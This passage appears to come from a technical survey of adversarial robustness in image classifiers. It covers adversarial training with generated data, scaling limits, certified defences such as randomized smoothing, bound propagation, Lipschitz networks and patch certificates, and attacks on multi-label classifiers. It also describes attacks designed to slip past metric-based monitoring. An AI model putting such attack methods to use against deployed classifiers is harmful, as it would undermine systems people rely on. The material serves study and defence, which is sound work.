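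| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

In this range, raising β lowers clean accuracy with little or no gain in robust accuracy. Going from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 percentage points and raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points, which could be chance. Above 3, both declined. Their network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. For WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that most of this research uses, Wu and colleagues cite 5 as the best value, so a setting tuned on one architecture can needlessly reduce accuracy on another.

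### More data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) gives a theoretical reason why robust training might need more data. In its model, inputs of one class scatter around a fixed vector of d values, and inputs of the other class scatter around the negative of that vector. Under suitable noise, one training example is enough for an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to √d, according to the account of the proof in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023).

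For example, suppose the pattern consists of 3,072 values of 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. A classifier scores a new input by multiplying each value by the corresponding value in its one training example from the positive class and adding up the products. For inputs of that class, the score averages 3,072 and varies by about 550, so the classifier is almost always right. But its weights are the values of that training example, so they are mostly noise. An attacker can use every weight by shifting each input value by 0.5, which lowers the score by about 3,900, enough to make it negative. If the classifier averages nine training examples, most of the noise in its weights cancels, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 1,800.

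Since 2021, most of the additional data has come from image generators. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that using a generator that produced better images in the same time raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. With images from the better generator, a WideResNet reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues.

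Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in each training run and tested with 40 steps of PGD:

| Generated share of the training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The first row probably exaggerates the benefit, because vision transformers overfit small datasets easily and Wu and colleagues did not stop training early. The last row is more surprising, because a network trained without any real CIFAR-10 images did almost as well as the best one. The generators don't need new photographs either. The 2023 paper trained its CIFAR-100 generator only on that dataset's training images. The generator gives the network a supply of fresh variations, so it can train for a long time without memorising particular images.

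### Scale and its predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could raise the score. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images from generators of differing quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). E is the loss that would remain if both N and D grew without limit, and lower-quality images raise it. The formula also predicted the loss for two generators that were not used in the fit.

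With good images, the formula implies that network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point higher. The paper's largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

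But the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

Bartoldson and colleagues compared this ceiling with human performance, using the answers of three team members who had examined their best network's errors. They assumed that people would get all the other images right, which gave an average human accuracy of 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. They take this agreement as a sign that both limits are caused by attacks that change what a picture shows.

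The agreement between the 90% limit and the human figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The limit is extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks. The human figure comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study and who misjudged more than a tenth of the same pictures even without an attack. It also measures how people cope with changes designed to fool a network. The formula still gives good reason to doubt that scale alone will close the gap, because its shorter-range predictions held up and the compute it projects is far out of reach.

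### The best results so far

The July 2026 compilation of RobustBench in *VanillaBench* has these leaders:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four results come from MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and co-workers that modifies a network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal features. The ImageNet score is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 score above it because its perturbation budget is half as large.

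The leaderboard had no model from after 2024. In a 2025 conference paper, Wu and colleagues measured 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their largest vision transformer, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. It is slightly less robust than the leaderboard's top models on both datasets, but its clean accuracy is two points higher on CIFAR-10 and seven points higher on CIFAR-100, a trade-off many users would prefer.

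Longer training contributed more to Wu and colleagues' results than the architecture they credit. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data, only 0.6 points above the 2023 WideResNet. The large one rose from 72.17% after 2,000 passes to 74.97% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues also report a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, but that comparison omits the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues had already published.

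### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, so readers can't see what the robustness cost. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related architecture:

| Dataset and norm | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, same or related architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only |
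|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points (30 models) |

About half of the matches, 94 of 184, are to a related architecture, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. The CIFAR-100 gap of 17.47 points looks too large for another reason. *VanillaBench* puts the leading CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the figure the paper uses for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, while its typical CIFAR-100 baseline is 80.75%. The 13.96 points from exact matches are therefore the safer estimate, although they rest on only ten models. (Some of the paper's figure captions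 also contradict its tables.)

Other features of the comparison make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. Many of the ordinary models' accuracies come from the papers that first described each architecture, sometimes years earlier and without generated images. On average, the robust models trail the best ordinary model of any kind by 7.7 to 29.5 points, but that gap includes differences in architecture and training data. The ten most robust models in each group are more relevant than the average to someone choosing a model today. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, their mean clean accuracy is 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, they trail by 13.06 points.

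### Is the trade-off inherent?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and co-workers argued that for some data no classifier can achieve both the highest possible accuracy and the highest possible robustness. The earlier example of cats and dogs that differ in two measurements illustrates this. The first measurement is noisy but hard for an attacker to reverse, and the second is more precise but easy to reverse. If they vary independently, the most accurate classifier uses both and is right 98.7% of the time, but only 7.6% of the time when an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2. The most robust classifier ignores the second measurement and is right 78.8% of the time under attack, but only 84.1% of the time without one. More data would not remove this trade-off, because each classifier is already the best possible for its purpose.

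Photographs may not be like this, since people recognise them accurately despite small adversarial changes. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, generated images also raised both accuracies at once, which would not have happened if the networks had already been at an unavoidable limit.

Pang and co-workers argued in 2022 that the conflict comes from the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the correct class probabilities change. They proposed that a network's output should follow those changes. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, also change the goal. They aim for a high probability that a random change to the input fails to fool the network, and they give less weight in training to the most damaging examples. This goal is easier to meet because random changes do far less harm than an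 attack, and a network can meet it while its robust accuracy stays low.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, kept the usual goal but found that standard adversarial training loses some clean accuracy on borderline images for almost no gain in robustness. They identified these as training images that a network classified correctly but that a change of less than a tenth of the budget could cause it to misclassify. They then trained new networks with weaker changes to these images, or none. Robust accuracy stayed almost the same, and suitably weakened changes raised clean accuracy. Weakening the changes to the other images greatly reduced robustness.

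That experiment used a small network on CIFAR-10, and it shows only that part of the loss of accuracy is avoidable. The argument for an inherent limit relies on constructed data, and nobody has shown how much of the loss on real photographs it explains. So far, better data and training have reduced the loss most on CIFAR-10. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100, where the network has to separate a hundred classes with a tenth as many training images for each. This larger loss could come from a shortage of data as easily as from a real conflict between accuracy and robustness.

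## Certified defences

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated norm and radius can alter a classifier's answer for a particular input. A failed attack proves much less, since a better attack might succeed. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be so small that a tiny change alters the answer.

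Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a certificate guarantees that no change of size up to r alters the prediction. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius, while an attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. Of those 900, an attack limited to radius r breaks 250, and a certificate covers 480. Robust accuracy is then between 48% and 65%, because the remaining 170 images may or may not have adversarial examples within r. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, but not below 48%.

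### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, that classifies by majority vote. The answer of g is the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ changes every pixel value. Lécuyer and co-workers proposed the method as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote alone can guarantee. Their procedure for one image has four steps:

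1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it gives that class.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the true probability of that class. The bound is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If p is above ½, output the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The second step needs fresh copies because reusing the copies used to select the class would overstate its frequency.

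If σ = 0.5 and f outputs "cat" for 90,300 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound p is about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. This means g will still output "cat" after any change with an ℓ2 length below 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of almost that length could shift all 3,072 values by almost 3 brightness levels each, or a single value by 163. The noise has a typical length of about 28, over forty times the radius.

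The certificate applies only to g. The original network f may still have an adversarial example very close to the image, but one such point hardly affects g's vote over a large region.

### Why the vote guarantees a radius

The proof by Cohen and colleagues resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker adds a change δ, so that the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead of x. The defender knows only that f outputs "cat" with probability at least p around x. Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that satisfies this condition and outputs "cat" least often around x + δ.

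Such a classifier can output "dog" only on a region that has probability 1 − p under the noise around x. The probability of "dog" at x + δ is highest when this region contains the points whose likelihood increases by the largest factor as the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ. For Gaussian noise, that factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore outputs "dog" for everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

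Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves "cat" with a probability of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.5 can reduce the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.61 at worst, and reducing it to one half takes a change of length at least 0.64. No method that uses only p and σ can certify a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond this one.

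The earlier argument that errors under noise imply nearby adversarial examples used the same arithmetic, but it had to assume a flat boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case for a smoothed classifier, so the distance of 0.23 calculated earlier for a 1% error rate is a guaranteed minimum, whatever the shape of the network's boundary.

### How samples and noise limit the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. If all n copies get the same class, the best lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly. The formula gives these maximum radii:

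| Noisy copies | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

In randomised smoothing, increasing the number of noisy copies of an image from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the largest certifiable radius by only about 55%. That radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and clean accuracy was 67%. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, and clean accuracy was 44%.

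Ordinary networks do badly on such noisy images because they were not trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead removes the noise from each image before classifying it, using a published diffusion model and a published image classifier with no further training of either. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, from a previous best of 57%. At radius 3, however, it was 13.1%, below the 23.4% of an earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very heavy.

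DiffPure's robustness has been tested only with attacks, but taking a vote over many noisy copies of the image gives a guarantee that holds however the denoiser behaves. Carlini and colleagues got better results from a single denoising pass than from the usual step-by-step process. The single pass produced blurry but faithful images, while the full process added sharp details that sometimes belonged to another class.

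Published tables can make smoothing look more flexible than it is, because they usually give the best noise level for each radius. The ImageNet classifier that scored 71.1% at radius 0.5 scored zero at radius 1, since 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.80. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) address this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by choosing σ separately for each image. A second smoothed model selects σ and certifies a radius within which that selection stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the classification. Their adapted ImageNet classifier certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1. A classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at both radii, with 64.4% and 52.4%, but certified nothing at radius 2, where the adapted classifier certified 17.0%.

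### Bound propagation

Bound propagation works through the network's layers and computes, for each neuron, a range that contains every value the neuron can take, whereas smoothing treats the network as a black box. Bound propagation suits the ℓ∞ norm, under which each input value has its own range.

For a layer that computes Wz + b, the formulas in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describe each range by its centre μ and radius r:

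new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is then applied to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the method computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class. If all these bounds are positive, the prediction is certified.

Consider a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that may each lie anywhere from −1 to 1. It has two neurons,

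a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and "cat" leads "dog" by 2.5 − a − b. Before the ReLU, both neurons have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so their range is −2 to 2. After it, the range is 0 to 2. The worst lead appears to be 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, so the method can't certify the answer.

But the lead is never below 0.5. Neuron a reaches 2 only if both inputs are 1, and b reaches 2 only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for these shared inputs, so it adds two worst cases that can't occur together. In a deep network, this error grows from layer to layer.

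A tighter relaxation keeps the connection to the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the ReLU of z never exceeds the straight line (z + 2)/2, so

a + b ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound on the lead improves from −1.5 to −0.5. This still isn't enough, because the straight line overestimates an "unstable" ReLU, meaning one whose input may be negative or positive.

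Branch-and-bound verifiers remove this error by considering the two signs separately. Splitting both neurons in the example gives four cases:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | a + b | Largest value | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The lead is positive in every case, which certifies "cat". With 30 unstable neurons there could be over a billion cases, so a verifier splits a case only when its bound is still too weak to certify the label. The verifier in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) selects many unresolved cases at a time, chooses a neuron to split in each, and bounds the new cases together.

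Brau and colleagues note that complete verification, which always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Every known method therefore takes a very long time on some networks. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

Another solution is to train a network for which simple bounds are good enough. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used intervals to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss and trained the network to minimise it. The bounds were weak on ordinary networks but became tight as the network adapted during training. Unlike PGD's estimate in adversarial training, the interval bound is never lower than the true worst-case loss.

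Training a network on a provable bound can restrict what it learns. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with networks trained this way. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, even with the same small architecture. They attribute the difference to excessive constraints on the bound-trained networks, in which many filters had become zero.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

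A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a network's logits have this property under the ℓ2 norm, the lead of the top class directly gives a certified radius:

R = lead / (L√2).

The √2 appears because the attacker can lower the top logit and raise the runner-up at the same time. For the cat picture with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the lead is 1.0, so the certified radius is 0.71 for a network with L = 1. Computing the radius takes one forward pass, and the certificate involves no sampling or probability of error.

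Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid constant L for the whole network, but usually one too large to be useful. If each of twenty layers can double the size of a change in its input, L is over a million, and the certified radius is less than a millionth of the top score's lead over the runner-up. Researchers therefore build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every input. They also have to train the network to produce large leads, because even with L = 1, small leads give certified radii that are valid but too small to be useful.

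These restrictions kept such networks small for years. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion weights by using updates that keep orthogonal matrices orthogonal. They also replaced convolutions with shifts of the internal features to neighbouring positions. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the edges preserves every distance only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

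Standard transformers can't use this method directly because their attention operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A certificate against patches

An attacker can change the pixels in an adversarial patch by any amount, so the change isn't confined to a small norm ball. *PatchCleanser* (2021) assumes that the attacker controls one region of limited size at an unknown position. It hides parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

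For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the required mask width as p + s − 1. A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. With masks placed 33 pixels apart, each mask must be 64 pixels wide, and six positions in each direction give 36 masks.

The classifier then works in two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
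2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and classify the image again with every possible second mask added. If all the answers for one of these masks agree with its original answer, output that answer. If this happens for none of them, output the majority answer.

Suppose a patch makes the network classify a picture of a banana as "toaster". The network still predicts "toaster" under the 35 masks that leave part of the patch visible, but it predicts "banana" under the one that covers the patch. The patch stays hidden when any second mask is added to that one, so the prediction remains "banana" and the defence outputs it.

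To certify a clean image, the defender checks that the network gives the correct label under every pair of masks, which takes 666 predictions with 36 masks. If it does, no patch of the assumed size can succeed. The first-round predictions can't all be the same wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the correct one. A wrong minority prediction can't be accepted in the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. The proof works for any classifier, though *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that PatchCleanser fine-tunes its network on partly hidden images so that certification succeeds more often.

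*PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls PatchCleanser the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers and extends the idea to multi-label ones. The guarantee does not hold if the patch is larger than assumed or if the attacker uses two separate patches.

### Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracies under the ℓ2 norm for Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz networks and for Carlini and colleagues' smoothing with a diffusion model.

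| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | smoothing, 2022 | 79.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | smoothing, 2022 | 65.5% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
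| ImageNet | 0.50 | smoothing, 2022 | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | smoothing, 2022 | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Smoothing certifies more images, even at somewhat larger radii, and its advantage is greatest on ImageNet. But each certificate requires thousands of predictions and holds only with 99.9% confidence. The smoothed classifiers were also trained on larger image datasets. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained without the extra data still reached 63.8% at radius 0.5, so the extra data explain little of the CIFAR-10 result.

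None of these figures can be compared directly with the attack-based record of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, which is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That budget allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which a certificate of radius 0.5 doesn't cover, while the certificate covers a change of 127 levels to a single value, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 certificate covers the whole ℓ∞ budget once its radius exceeds 1.74. At radius 1.75, the adapted classifier of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 8.83%, which is a lower bound on its ℓ∞ robust accuracy. The bound is very loose because the ℓ2 ball also contains many changes outside the ℓ∞ budget.

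Scores at the same norm and radius are easier to compare. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best attack-based score is 87.28% and the certified accuracy in the table is 65.5%. The adversarially trained network may be more robust, but the 22-point gap doesn't prove it, because the attack-based score is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the certified accuracy is a lower bound.

### Objections and replies

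Critics say that the certified radii are too small to matter. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A sticker on a stop sign changes the image far more. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so higher resolution should permit larger radii. But a larger radius isn't always better. In the MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues described earlier, a model certified at a large budget had to keep its answer on digits that people read differently.

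Inference time is a more practical problem. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie without changing the winner.

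*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote over noisy copies of an image, then calibrates its predictions to obtain radii that hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear near the image, and reports certification almost ten times faster. Lipschitz networks do not need this vote, but they are much less accurate on ImageNet.

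A proof of robustness under one norm guarantees little under others. Researchers can change the noise to suit a different norm. For example, an earlier method listed in the Laplace-bridged paper used uniform noise to certify 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 1. PatchCleanser's certificate doesn't use a norm at all. But in each case the defender has to decide in advance which changes to cover, and an attacker can use others. The argument that defences should at least withstand small norm-bounded changes applies here too, with the same limits as for attack-based tests.

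A certified prediction may also be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy excludes these cases because the test images are labelled. Someone using the classifier on a new image gets a class and a radius, but no indication of whether the class is correct. The ImageNet network with 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 misclassifies 43% of clean images, and it can certify those wrong predictions too.

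## What changes when an input has several labels

A multi-label classifier decides whether each label applies to an input, so an attacker can try to change one, several or all of these decisions. An attack can therefore look strong by one measure and weak by another. What is known about single-label classifiers applies only partly, even if we treat each decision as a single-label problem.

### Scores, thresholds and the top k

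A typical multi-label network replaces the softmax with a sigmoid,

p_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_j)),

which converts the score z_j of each label separately. The classifier outputs every label whose p_j reaches a threshold, often 0.5. With the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the earlier cat picture, softmax gave 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the answer was "cat". The sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.52, so the answer is "cat, dog and frog". If all three scores were negative, the classifier would output no label at all. With 20 labels there are over a million possible answers.

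Some systems instead output the k labels with the highest scores. Sun, Xu and colleagues (*When Measures are Unreliable*, 2023) explain that the best threshold is usually hard to find, while k is easier to choose for a given application, such as search or recommendation. Under this rule, a label can drop out of the output without its own score changing, if another label's score rises above it.

### Why labels depend on each other

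Some labels tend to occur together, such as computer mouse and keyboard (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022, *MultiGuard*). The simplest training method, binary relevance, ignores these links and trains one yes-or-no classifier per label. According to Read (2022), in *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer*, researchers long assumed that the best accuracy required modelling the links. They now accept that many tasks don't require it, although models that link the labels often still do better, for reasons that are only partly understood.

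Labels can also become linked inside the network. Most deep classifiers compute all their scores from the same internal features, so changing those features can change many scores at once, even for unrelated labels. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* that an attacker who alters one label may therefore alter others by accident.

### What counts as an attack

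*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gave the definitions that later work builds on. Let y_j be 1 if label j belongs to the image x and −1 if it doesn't, and let h_j(x) be the classifier's decision about label j. The altered image x + δ must be close to x and have the same correct labels.

- An untargeted attack succeeds if h_j(x + δ) ≠ y_j for at least one label j.
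- A targeted attack has a set A of labels to change and a set B of labels to preserve. It succeeds if h_a(x + δ) ≠ y_a for every label a in A, and h_b(x + δ) = y_b for every label b in B.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a set A of labels to change and a set B of labels to keep. A must contain at least one label, and the two sets can't overlap. Labels in neither set may change or stay the same. Song and colleagues either assume that the classifier got every label right before the attack or consider only the labels it got right. With 20 labels, each of which can be in A, in B or in neither, there are about 3.5 billion possible targeted attacks on one image, compared with 19 for a single-label classifier with 20 classes.

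The set B matters to attackers who need a disguise. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) describes apps that spy on a phone's owner. The makers of these apps want to hide the labels for recording calls and reading private files but keep a milder one, such as location tracking, so that the apps can pass as tools for parents.

Most of the attack goals in the experiments of Song and colleagues fit this scheme:

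| Goal | A (change) | B (preserve) |
|---|---|---|
| remove a label | one label that is present | all other labels |
| add a label | one label that is absent | all other labels |
| swap labels | one present and one absent label | all other labels |
| reverse everything | all labels | none |

Other attack goals are based on counts. Liu and colleagues call an attack successful if the classifier outputs at least a given number of labels, regardless of which ones. Yang and colleagues ask how many of the classifier's decisions an attacker can reverse at once.

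### How to measure the damage

A multi-label answer can be partly right, so researchers use several measures:

- Hamming loss is the share of all label decisions that are wrong.
- Subset loss is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 if the whole set is right.
- Ranking loss looks at pairs of one present and one absent label, and is the share of pairs in which the absent label has the higher score.
- Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring labels that are correct.
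- Recall at k is the share of the correct labels that are among the k highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a photograph shows a beach, a dog and a child, and the classifier gives these labels scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It gives the absent labels "boat", "car" and "sheep" scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold is 0.5, and k is 2.

| Attack | Hamming loss | Ranking loss | Precision at 2 | Recall at 2 |
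|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| halve every score | 50% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| lower "dog" to 0.05 | 17% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| raise "boat" to 0.95 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

Halving the scores removes all three correct labels from the thresholded answer, which gives the highest Hamming loss in the table. It does not change the other measures, because the order of the scores stays the same. Hiding the dog does not change precision or recall at 2, because "child" takes its place. Sun and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this by pushing a chosen label out of the top k and moving other correct labels up, so that someone who monitors only these averages will not notice.

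The same disagreement appears in experiments. Song and colleagues tried to reverse all 20 labels on images from VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs. One of their attacks, which works only on the order of the scores, put over 99% of the label pairs in the order the attacker wanted but moved only about 10% of the labels across the threshold.

Hamming loss can also be low despite a severe failure when few labels are present. According to Yang and colleagues, a VOC 2012 image has 1.39 of the 20 labels on average, so an attack that made the classifier predict no labels for any image would produce a Hamming loss of only about 7%. Song and colleagues' network already had a Hamming loss of 4.9% on clean images.

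### Is it just many binary classifiers?

*A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) describes training one binary classifier per label as a straightforward way to build a multi-label classifier. Each binary classifier is a single-label classifier with two classes. One could therefore argue that, if a multi-label classifier is just a collection of these, the attacks, defences and guarantees from the previous sections should work on each label, and so on the whole classifier.

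Binary relevance predicts each label separately. Song and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it splits into unrelated parts that existing attacks can easily handle. Many networks are not built this way, and there is a good reason to link labels, since predicting them separately can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a blurred photograph shows only a wolf with probability 40%, only a husky with probability 40%, and both with probability 20%. Each label is then present with probability 60%, so a classifier that decides label by label outputs both. This gives the lowest expected Hamming loss, but the complete answer is right only 20% of the time, while "wolf" alone would be right 40% of the time. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) points out that the probabilities of the individual labels are not enough to minimise subset loss, which counts an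 answer as wrong unless every label is right.

Single-label results still apply exactly to an attack on one label, however the network was built. An attacker who wants to remove "dog" can ignore the other outputs and treat the whole network as a dog detector. The results also apply exactly to an untargeted attack, which needs only one error. If the smallest changes that reverse three labels are 5, 3 and 8 brightness levels, the smallest untargeted change is 3.

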